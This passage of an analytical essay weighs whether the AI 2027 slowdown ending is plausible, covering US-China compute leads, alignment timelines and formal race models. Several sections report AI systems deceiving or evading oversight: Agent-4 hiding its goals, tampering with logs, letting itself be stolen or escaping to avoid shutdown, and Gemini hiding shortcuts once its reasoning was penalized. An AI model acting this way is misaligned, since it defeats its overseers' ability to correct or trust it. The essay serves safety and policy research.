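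Electricity also favors China over time. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the United States about 200. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but called this lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect energy to hold America back by 2027 or 2028, when it expects chips to be scarcer than power.

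For these reasons, the authors concede that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. Their forecasts have since moved earlier, toward 2027, which strengthens their case. But a long slowdown would delay the decisive period. A pause of several months would use up little of America's compute advantage, but a pause of several years could last until China had enough chips of its own.

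A war over Taiwan could change the balance of computing power sooner. America would keep the chips it already had but lose most of its supply of new ones.

### A breakthrough that needs few chips

A rival could also erase a large compute advantage by finding a much more efficient way to build AI. If DeepCent discovered a method that got five times as much out of every chip, it would cancel out OpenBrain's five-to-one advantage until OpenBrain had the method too.

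DeepSeek's R1 seemed at first to be a breakthrough because early reports put its training budget at $6 million, far below what American companies were spending. The AI Futures Project thinks the real cost was closer to $1.6 billion and that DeepSeek succeeded because it had bought many chips just before the export controls took effect. The project's comparison of R1 with American models released around the same time also suggested that the American models performed better for their price.

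A real breakthrough would help America more than China once both had it, because America has more chips to use it on. Until now, such breakthroughs have spread quickly. In the slowdown ending, however, the security that keeps DeepCent from copying Safer-2 would also keep OpenBrain from learning any new method DeepCent discovered.

OpenBrain can run more experiments than DeepCent, so it would also be more likely to find a method that makes AI much more efficient. But it spends part of its compute on alignment and rejects methods that make its AI's reasoning unreadable, while DeepCent has no such limits. If the method also made AI harder to understand, it would help DeepCent most. OpenBrain, which gave up its lead to make its AI's reasoning transparent, would have to abandon that transparency or fall behind.

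## How much time alignment work would need

OpenBrain takes about three months to replace the dangerous Agent-4 with an AI it can trust, and about three more to reach superintelligence, AI far smarter than people in every field. The scenario's writers now think that doing this safely would take many years. Anthropic's chief executive thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. America's current lead of roughly six to nine months would cover OpenBrain's schedule and might be enough for a year's pause, but it is far less than many years.

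### The schedule in the scenario

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's alignment plan has five steps:

1. In October 2027, it trains Safer-1, which is misaligned but reasons in English. The researchers use special techniques to keep it from hiding its meaning in euphemisms, coded messages or subtle biases.
2. In November and December, they train Safer-1 in many different ways. Each time, they read its reasoning to see which parts of the Spec, OpenBrain's written description of how its AIs should behave, it has really adopted.
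3. By January 2028, they have a training method that works, and they use it to make Safer-2, which has the same basic design as Safer-1 but the right goals.
4. By February, they have Safer-3, a much smarter AI with a design closer to Agent-4's. People can no longer read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can.
5. They keep going in the same way, with each AI checking its successor, and reach superintelligence with Safer-4 in April.

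People can check the work themselves only until January. From then on, they depend on one AI's account of what another is thinking.

The new training method also uses compute. *AI 2027* lists techniques it might include, and *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one: using 40% of the compute budget for alignment training instead of 1%. If that means OpenBrain's whole budget, OpenBrain would have about three times DeepCent's compute for everything else, down from five times. By the square-root rule used earlier, it would then need almost five months, instead of 3.6, to turn a tie into a two-month lead.

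### Why three months is enough in the story

AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming. People read and debate the experiment reports and the arguments that each new AI is safe, because they don't fully trust the AIs.

Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, so three months with it would yield five years' worth of alignment work if alignment research sped up as much as research on algorithms does. That is doubtful if people have to check the results. Suppose the job would take five years without AI, and a tenth of that time goes into reading and judging that only people can do. Safer-1 would cut the other 54 months to less than three, but the human part would still take six, so the job would take almost nine months. If DeepCent moved two-thirds as fast as OpenBrain, OpenBrain would need a lead of nearly six months to finish in time.

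Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, expect human understanding to limit safety research. They have drafted a roadmap for a company with only a short lead to use for safety work. According to a summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they think that beyond a certain point smarter AIs would not get more safety research done. The company would have to hold the AIs back until people understood the results well enough to be sure they were correct.

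The schedule also depends on a solution existing. In the story, some training method does produce the right goals, and the researchers find it within about two months and can tell that it worked. OpenBrain also gets a head start from Agent-4's secret discoveries about the inner workings of neural networks, which humans turn out to be able to understand.

Anthropic describes a plan similar to the scenario's on its Alignment Science blog. Researchers audit a model by several methods during training. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later part of the training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when, as best they can tell, the model is well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans or try to explain why the problem seems intractable. This process could take a month or never succeed, and in the scenario it succeeds quickly.

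### How easily readable reasoning can mislead

OpenBrain can work this fast only if Safer-1's written reasoning accurately shows what it is planning. To keep the reasoning accurate, the company avoids training the AI to make its thoughts look nice.

Google broke this rule by accident and described the result in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, it mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this didn't show that it took fewer overall, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone could have overestimated how much it had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

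This was one training run, and taking shortcuts is much less serious than plotting against the developer. But it shows that a company can know the rule and still break it by mistake, and OpenBrain is changing its training constantly and in a hurry. Google could also count the unmentioned shortcuts, presumably because a shortcut leaves traces in the finished work, while a plan to betray the developer next year might leave none.

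Even if OpenBrain never makes this mistake, it still selects for reasoning that looks good, because it discards the AIs whose thoughts look bad. Max Harms makes this objection in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. Harms agrees that OpenBrain should keep the reasoning in English and not train it directly. But he says that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe is an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training an AI against the signs people use to catch it misbehaving.

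Suppose OpenBrain tries 100 training methods. Ninety produce AIs that reveal bad goals in their written reasoning, five produce aligned AIs, and five produce AIs that have bad goals but don't write them down. The researchers reject the 90 and keep the other ten, half of which are misaligned. Trying another 100 methods wouldn't improve those odds. The researchers would need a second test that doesn't rely on the written reasoning, such as the lie detector they built from Agent-4's messages. They would have to trust that test without having tried it on an AI that hides its goals this well.

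The LessWrong post argued in late 2025 that AIs that reason in English would probably stall before they could do the work of the best human programmers. If so, OpenBrain would have to invent a new design that was both powerful and readable before it could start on Safer-1. The post extrapolated from models that could complete about two hours' worth of skilled work, and models have since gone far beyond its projections. But if AIs that think in unreadable numbers turn out to be much better researchers, keeping the reasoning readable will use up more of the lead than it does in the story.

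### Harms's other objections

Harms, writing for himself and not for MIRI as a whole, thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He calls it an exercise in hope, but not as an insult, since he has written one himself. He considers only the race ending realistic.

Some of the miracles that the slowdown ending needs have to happen before alignment work can start. Harms expects Agent-4 to have read the scenario and to know that a committee might shut it down. It would therefore escape from its data centers beforehand and set up contingencies that take effect if anyone turns it off. In that case, a longer lead over China would hardly help OpenBrain.

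He also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks people who are used to managing other people would ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country rolled back its AI anyway, he expects the other to overtake it. If both paused, some developers would take their models to a third country and continue there. He thinks that only a global moratorium is likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

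Yet Harms is fairly optimistic about what people could do with more time. Researchers already do useful alignment work on existing models, so he rejects the argument that they have to build more dangerous ones to learn anything. If the world reaches 2050 without handing control to AI or causing some other huge disaster, he thinks it will probably be safe.

Similarly, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If they are right, a pause that ended before 2030 would be too short, however well researchers used it.

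### The authors' own estimates have grown

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July, this time as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that its development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

Kokotajlo gave his reasons later that month in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), she asks why companies can't fix problems as they appear. Her example is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. OpenAI will presumably learn from it and make a repeat less likely.

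Kokotajlo answered that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden. A misaligned AI that understands its situation can conceal its goals until it no longer has to, so developers lack a quick and reliable way to tell whether they have succeeded. But OpenBrain's schedule is possible only if researchers can see what went wrong after each attempt.

He also expects the delays to add up. AI may go through several fundamental design changes on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers will probably have to stop and start over more than once. Safety measures also take time, and an aligned AI may need more computing, and therefore longer training, than an unaligned one.

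He questioned whether all this could be done in three months. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for people working without AI help. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, as good as humans and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish in a few years.

That last estimate assumes that the AI researchers are already aligned. OpenBrain has no aligned AI researchers until Safer-2 is ready in January, so the few years Kokotajlo estimates should be compared with the three months between Safer-2 and Safer-4. OpenBrain also has a much smaller workforce than the estimate assumes, with about half a million copies of Agent-4 at the time of the vote. By his current estimate, the second half of the schedule is even less realistic than the first.

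80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports his view that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world is not on course to have that time. Even with the decade-long slowdown he recommends, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026) is more optimistic. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, even if it gave developers only an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. They would have to use that time to improve alignment.

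Amodei says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he says they offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Harms made much the same point in 2025, though he expects the work to take far longer.

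But the extra time would have to come soon. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible in the same period. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better, however long that takes.

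On December 1, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project to Amodei's second essay on the subject. He read Amodei as implying that America could make the risk very small mostly by slowing down at home. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. They don't believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

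Amodei and Lifland disagree less about the value of a year than these statements suggest. If an extra year cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, Amodei could fairly say that it had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland that the risk was still far from small. Neither gives figures for how much each year would help. Amodei runs a company that would have to slow down, so he has a reason to prefer a short delay, but he is asking for more restraint than the law requires of his competitors.

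### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, approaches the question from the other direction. He asks how much time for safety work a given amount of political will would provide, and how dangerous the result would be:

- **Plan A:** Countries cooperate closely, which provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled development of more powerful AI.
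- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety and then quickly hands the work over to AIs, perhaps in an improvised way.
- **Plan D:** The company's leaders do little, and a small team inside it reduces the risk as best it can with limited compute.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes an effort, so the priority is to build political will.

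He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Time accounts for only part of the difference, because the countries in Plan A also cooperate and invest much more in safety. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

OpenBrain's slowdown is closest to Plan C, though the government's takeover of other companies' chips goes further than Plan C requires. OpenBrain's lead is at the very bottom of Greenblatt's range, while America's present lead is nearer the top.

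Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap works out Plan C in detail for leads of one to 12 months. They advise the company to keep improving its AI until it is just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, then pause. A later pause is more productive because better AIs can do more of the safety work. They recommend using most of the lead during the pause and saving the rest for the AIs that take over the research, which will also need time to make their successors safe. OpenBrain arguably pauses too late, since Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any human by September and the company has to go back to a weaker AI before it can use the pause.

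Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, and they don't expect a company to follow a plan this sensible. Even if one did, they think a misaligned AI takeover would arguably still be the most likely outcome. They therefore think a lead of a few months is worth using well but isn't enough time to solve alignment.

The roadmap also considers copying human brains into computers, so that people could think as fast as AIs and would never have to hand control to them. With powerful AIs, this would take three to five years and perhaps trillions of dollars, though that is a very low-confidence guess. The roadmap describes the approach as almost hopeless under Plan C.

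### The estimates compared

All these figures are judgments, because nobody has yet aligned an AI much smarter than people. They also estimate the time needed for different goals, from making the best use of a short lead to making the risk very small.

If an American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's, as Parrack estimates, a lead of six to nine months allows a pause of about 11 to 17 months. That could cover the shorter of Amodei's two figures, but not the few years that Kokotajlo thinks aligned AI researchers would need.

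| Source | Time | What it is meant to achieve | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Three months, or six to superintelligence | An AI that OpenBrain can trust | A story in which AIs do most of the work and a solution exists |
| *AI 2027* | Many years | The same alignment work by hundreds of top researchers without AI | The authors' judgment |
| *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* | One to 12 months | The best use of a short lead, with takeover arguably still the likeliest outcome | A rough draft of a plan |
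| Amodei | An extra year or two | A greatly reduced risk | His view that current models are worth studying |
| Rodriguez and Cox, quoting Kokotajlo | Probably more than a year; a few years with a billion aligned AI researchers; probably over a decade for people alone | Aligned superintelligence | Hidden failures, repeated restarts and the cost of safety measures |
| *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* | Three to five years | Human minds running at AI speed | A guess made with very low confidence |
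| Bensinger and colleagues | At least until 2030 | Avoiding a catastrophe | MIRI scientists' view of current methods |
| Greenblatt | Ten years | A takeover risk of 7% | His own estimate, which also assumes close international cooperation |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Ten years | A safer route to superintelligence | A recommended scenario |
| Lifland | Many years | A very small risk | The AI Futures Project's judgment in December 2026 |
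| Mowshowitz, reporting Christiano | No fixed length | Much better alignment and security | His forecast of a possible takeover within 6–12 months |

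## The ending replayed with China weeks behind or level

If China's DeepCent were level with OpenBrain at the vote, or only two weeks behind, the slowdown in *AI 2027* would put OpenBrain two to three months behind DeepCent, which would probably build superintelligence first. Slowing down might still be the better choice, because DeepCent's AI would probably be misaligned too, and China would not control it. But America could not count on pulling ahead again, so the ending would probably need China to slow down as well.

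### How the gap between rivals affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

score = c − s

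The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two options are equally good when

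s = Δ / e

That is as careful as the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake it. (If Δ is larger than e, the leader can take complete precautions.)

A gap of 1 is as large as the boost a team would get from dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't convert the gap into months, but *AI 2027* suggests a rough conversion. OpenBrain needs three months to replace Agent-4 with an aligned AI of equal ability. If that is the whole delay from taking every precaution, a three-month lead is a gap of 1.

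| Lead | Gap (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two months | 0.67 | 33% | 0% |
| One month | 0.33 | 67% | 33% |
| Two weeks | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| Level | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The zeros appear only because complete precautions remove all risk in this model. The pattern is more useful than the percentages. Once the lead is long enough for complete precautions, extra months make no difference, but below that point every lost week adds danger. Level teams take no precautions, because if one were careful, the careless one would win and cause the disaster anyway.

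Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses s = μ/(en), where μ is the highest capability a team can have. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know nobody's capability, and 67% if each knows either its own or everyone's.

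Adding teams usually increases the danger too. If μ is 0.5 and all capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, as the American companies do in the slowdown ending. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust or working on joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model with a promise to share very large profits from AI. This should reduce enmity, since the losers would get part of the winner's gains.

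The teams in this model choose once and never respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster that would ruin both firms becomes possible when the better AI gets ahead of it. For two firms that are level with each other and with safety research, pacing together pays at least as well as racing when

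λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster if both race, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race. Suppose profits would grow by 40% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed. Pacing then costs the firms 20 percentage points of growth a year, so it pays if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 20% a year.

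In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-maximizing firms race when risk is low, and only pacing is stable when risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A tie can produce restraint, which it never does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But tied firms pause only if their AI is not too far ahead of safety research; otherwise they race. Agent-4 may already be too far ahead in October 2027, so a tie that would have led to a pause a year earlier might lead to a race by then. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

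### The five starting points

The replays below are original analysis based on the scenario's figures, not published forecasts. Each begins with the October 2027 vote and changes only the size of the lead. OpenBrain still needs three months to get from Agent-4 to Safer-2. In the race ending, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December, about two months after the vote. DeepCent is two-thirds as fast as OpenBrain at equal capability, so it would need about three months to reach superintelligence from Agent-4's level.

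| OpenBrain's position at the vote | Position after the rollback, by the AI each company uses | Position in January, when Safer-2 is ready | When DeepCent could have superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six to nine months ahead | Three and a half to six and a half months ahead | Four to seven months ahead | October 2028 to March 2029 |
| Two months ahead | Two weeks behind | Level | April 2028 |
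| Two weeks ahead | Two months behind | Just over two months behind | Early February 2028 |
| Level | Two and a half months behind | Three months behind | Mid-January 2028 |
| Two months behind | Four and a half months behind | Five months behind | Mid-November 2027 |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain doesn't have a superintelligence, Safer-4, until April 2028, even with the other American companies' chips. If DeepCent is two weeks behind or closer at the vote, it builds superintelligence first. American cyberattacks that slowed DeepCent by a quarter would delay it only until mid-March if it started two weeks behind, or mid-February if it started level. The dates could easily be off by weeks, but the order would change only if DeepCent were much slower than assumed or OpenBrain checked its AIs less carefully.

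### Six to nine months ahead

The vote should pass more easily with a lead as long as America's probably is today, because the opponents' main argument in October is that DeepCent is just two months behind. OpenBrain would stay ahead throughout the rollback and could give about six months or more to the researchers who beg for more time in April.

The economist Li Gan reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind gets most of its progress by copying. It takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because it has less and less left to copy. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for those 12 months, and 27% if both pause. The overall level of danger is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative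 than the percentages. For a one-year pause, China's cooperation adds little. Only a joint pause can safely last longer, and in Gan's model a two-year one lowers the risk to 7%. (These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.)

OpenBrain's nearest competitor might then be American. The government would need the merger mainly to keep domestic rivals from overtaking OpenBrain during the pause, since OpenBrain could stay ahead of China without those rivals' chips.

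In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing labs would go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and that a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly. Real lab leaders describe the same problem, which a long lead over China doesn't solve. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and they want governments or other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone.

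The ending could also still work if OpenBrain had close American rivals. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, has an AI called Elara-3 that turns out to be aligned. When the government shuts down Agent-4, it sells most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris and doesn't have to wait three months for a trustworthy AI.

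America would have the stronger bargaining position in talks with China but little desire to use it, since in the race ending it refuses a deal when its lead is only three months.

### Two months ahead

This is the case in *AI 2027*, and the vote could easily go the other way. OpenBrain's CEO also suggests a compromise between the story's two options, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. This would appeal to anyone who wanted to look responsible without losing the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

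If the committee does slow down, both companies could have superintelligence by April. In the scenario, China gets there a little later, with DeepCent-2 superhuman at everything by June, and the American cyberattacks could explain the difference. The merger comes just in time, because a two-month court delay could put DeepCent ahead, and DeepCent-2 would then be the stronger side when the two AIs bargain in July.

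### Two weeks ahead

If America led by only two weeks, the committee would probably vote against the slowdown. If it voted in favor, OpenBrain would immediately be using an AI two months behind DeepCent's, and the merger would come too late to prevent a Chinese superintelligence in February or March. The committee would also face growing pressure to reverse its decision. OpenBrain could switch Agent-4 back on, and the four members who had opposed the slowdown would need to win over only two others.

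The main reply is that China would not win either, because DeepCent's AI would probably be misaligned too. In the AI Futures Project's alternative scenario, American leaders fear losing the race to China but conclude that if America continues with a misaligned AI, "the AI would win". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a broader case against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

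A simple calculation shows how much the reply depends on the risk. Suppose the AI that arrives first has the same chance p of being misaligned whether it is American or Chinese. Let g be the chance that slowing down leads to a good outcome after all, through a deal, a Chinese slowdown or a late American recovery. On the scale from *Racing to the Precipice*:

value of racing = 1 − p

value of slowing down = g + (1 − g)(1 − p)(1 − e)

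If officials consider a Chinese victory as bad as an AI takeover, e is 1 and slowing down is better when g is greater than 1 − p. Slowing down then needs more than a 10% chance of working if the chance of misalignment is 90%, and more than an 80% chance if it is 20%. If officials consider a Chinese victory only half as bad as a takeover, these thresholds fall to about 5% and 67%.

The reply is therefore strong only if officials are fairly sure that the AI is misaligned, and in October the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. Even a two-week lead would leave time to gather better evidence. In the alternative scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for a week. Agent-4 tampers with its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shut it down. They publish part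 of the report, and China, which has secretly obtained Agent-4, stops running its own copies as a precaution. OpenBrain could likewise spend a week on tests and share the results before deciding on a three-month rollback.

Being two months behind would also matter less if small leads didn't decide who controls the future. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine doubts that they do. He or she expects automated researchers to speed up progress much less than the scenario assumes, because experiments need so many chips, and thinks nuclear deterrence would limit what a country could do with better AI. If so, America could recover from a temporary Chinese lead. But the danger from Agent-4 would also develop more slowly, so the committee would have less reason to shut it down quickly.

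### Level with China

If OpenBrain and DeepCent were level, a rollback by America alone would immediately leave OpenBrain two and a half months behind. The committee would be more likely to approve a slowdown that took effect only if China slowed down too. In *AI 2027*, a last-minute treaty seems extreme and unlikely to the people around the committee, but that month China publicly joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause.

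A close race should give both governments more reason to accept a deal. If neither side could expect to win and both feared a takeover, each would gain from stopping together. In *AI 2027*, the companies are level when the talks fail in December, but America can still expect to pull ahead because it has more chips.

Yitz (2025), in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, imagines how the advantage in chips could disappear. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, engineers at TSMC destroy their own factory, and both countries expect to need over four years to build a replacement. A reader, StanislavKrym, thought a similar loss of Taiwan would leave both sides with equally misaligned AIs by 2030, with no room to slow down and reassess. If only one side slowed down, the world would get a powerful misaligned AI and a weak aligned one. In that case, merging American companies would help much less, because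 their combined stock of chips would hardly grow.

Cheating is also harder to stop when the countries are level. In Gan's model of agreements, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so the leader has that long to detect and respond to secret Chinese progress. If that follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries start level, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day.

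An agreement between equals can then last only if a short head start isn't decisive. With Gan's illustrative costs, such an agreement could hold for about 12 months if a country needed a 12-month head start to gain a decisive advantage, but not at all if six months were enough. An agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind could last almost 19 months. Officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether six months would be enough to leave an opponent defenseless. If so, no agreement would last unless monitoring became cheaper.

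The merger might be more useful in these talks as a threat than as a way to win. America could offer to keep its companies separate if China paused. If America merged them first, China would have a reason to race to superintelligence, which it could reach in three months, before the American chips had much effect.

A deal in such a close race could also require large concessions from America. In the alternative scenario, although America has narrowly regained the lead by December 2027, its aligned AI settles for a quarter of the resources of space, and two misaligned AIs get the rest. The misaligned AIs are weaker than America and its AI, but they have biological weapons and influence over several countries' armed forces, and they care much less about the deaths a war would cause. Kokotajlo comments that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty within a few months seems too fast and too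 optimistic, but he takes it seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises.

### Two months behind China

China has half as many chips as OpenBrain, so it is unlikely to take the lead unless it steals a model or finds a better method. In the alternative scenario, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent's AI learns from the stolen model, and by early November China is ahead for the first time. Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 simply accepts being shut down. The closer China is to OpenBrain, the more useful an ally it would be to an AI trying to escape.

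A vote to roll back would now put OpenBrain four and a half months behind, while DeepCent might need only one more month to reach superintelligence. The committee seems very unlikely to agree to that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's previous move. Government officials have more to lose than players in an experiment, but they would face the same kind of pressure. The Pentagon already has a plan for attacking Chinese data centers, and the risk of war would be greatest in this case.

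In the alternative scenario, America recovers within about a month because Elaris already has an aligned AI and DeepCent has stopped using Agent-4. OpenBrain has neither advantage in the original story. Its five-to-one advantage in chips after a merger would help only if DeepCent took much longer than a month to reach superintelligence.

The outcome would also depend on how China got ahead. In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes a paused leader by copying has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Even after a three-year pause, the leader still reaches the final stage first. A Chinese lab that got ahead through its own discoveries would not slow down like that.

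China would have more bargaining power, and it would have time to pause if it took misalignment seriously. It might instead behave as America does in the scenario and refuse to stop while it was winning. In one AI Futures Project tabletop exercise, a cautious and competent Chinese government tried to stop the race while it was behind. It had little to offer America, which was unconcerned about AI takeover, and the AIs won easily. In another, America proposed a pause, China accepted, and humans stayed in control. Two games prove little, but they suggest that a slowdown is easier to arrange if the country that wants it is ahead. If China were ahead, the best hope might be that its leaders were more cautious than America's are in *AI 2027*.

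### When the two sides misjudge the gap

No committee would know exactly which of these cases it was in. In July 2026, the same Chinese model, Kimi K3, was about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on another. With the conversion used above and enmity at 1, a six-week lead gives a 50% chance of disaster and a five-month lead gives none. A committee could judge the lead long enough for a slowdown or too short, depending on which index it used.

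Misjudging the lead in either direction is dangerous. If OpenBrain were six months ahead but believed it was two weeks ahead, it would race unnecessarily. If it were level but believed it was six months ahead, it would roll back and discover too late that China had passed it. In the alternative scenario, American intelligence notices that DeepCent's AI has become far better within two months but doesn't know about the theft that caused the jump. It would then have reason to assume the worst the next time it estimated China's progress.

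More openness would help only under certain conditions. Evidence of a six-month lead could reassure the committee that it had time, while evidence of a tie could frighten both sides into racing, as in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The firms in their model can respond to each other's moves, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Inference Magazine's reviewer thinks both governments have an interest in verifying each other's capabilities. Verification would be most useful if they could still respond to the results by slowing down together.

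## Advice that relies on a lead: widening it and spending it

OpenBrain happens to have a lead when it needs one, but some people want America to build a longer lead on purpose and spend part of it on making AI safe. The strategy suits a lead of nine months or more. With a two-month lead, American labs could pause for less than four months before China caught up. If the two countries were nearly level, the labs could pause for only a few weeks.

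### A quarter of the lead for safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe and still be in front. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, America would have to fear both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate America. He called this a dilemma "where there are no options".

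He agreed with opponents of AI regulation that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down, so he wanted America to have a big enough lead first. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred to hold China back with export controls on chips, though he admitted that this might not work.

Amodei thought the problem was easier to solve among American companies, because one law can bind them all, while no authority governs both America and China. He expected the two governments to keep racing unless someone produced truly convincing evidence that AI endangered civilization, and he told people who wanted a pause to look for that evidence first.

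America has never had the two-year lead in his example. A quarter of today's lead of six to nine months would be six to ten weeks. A quarter of a two-month lead would be two weeks, and a quarter of a two-week lead would be three or four days. If China moved as fast as America, the lead would have to be at least a year for OpenBrain's three-month detour to fit within a quarter of it.

### Widening the lead with chip controls

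Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for a wider lead by describing two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable to the newest of them until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic calls that neck-and-neck, although OpenBrain's lead in AI 2027 is even shorter when the committee votes to slow down.

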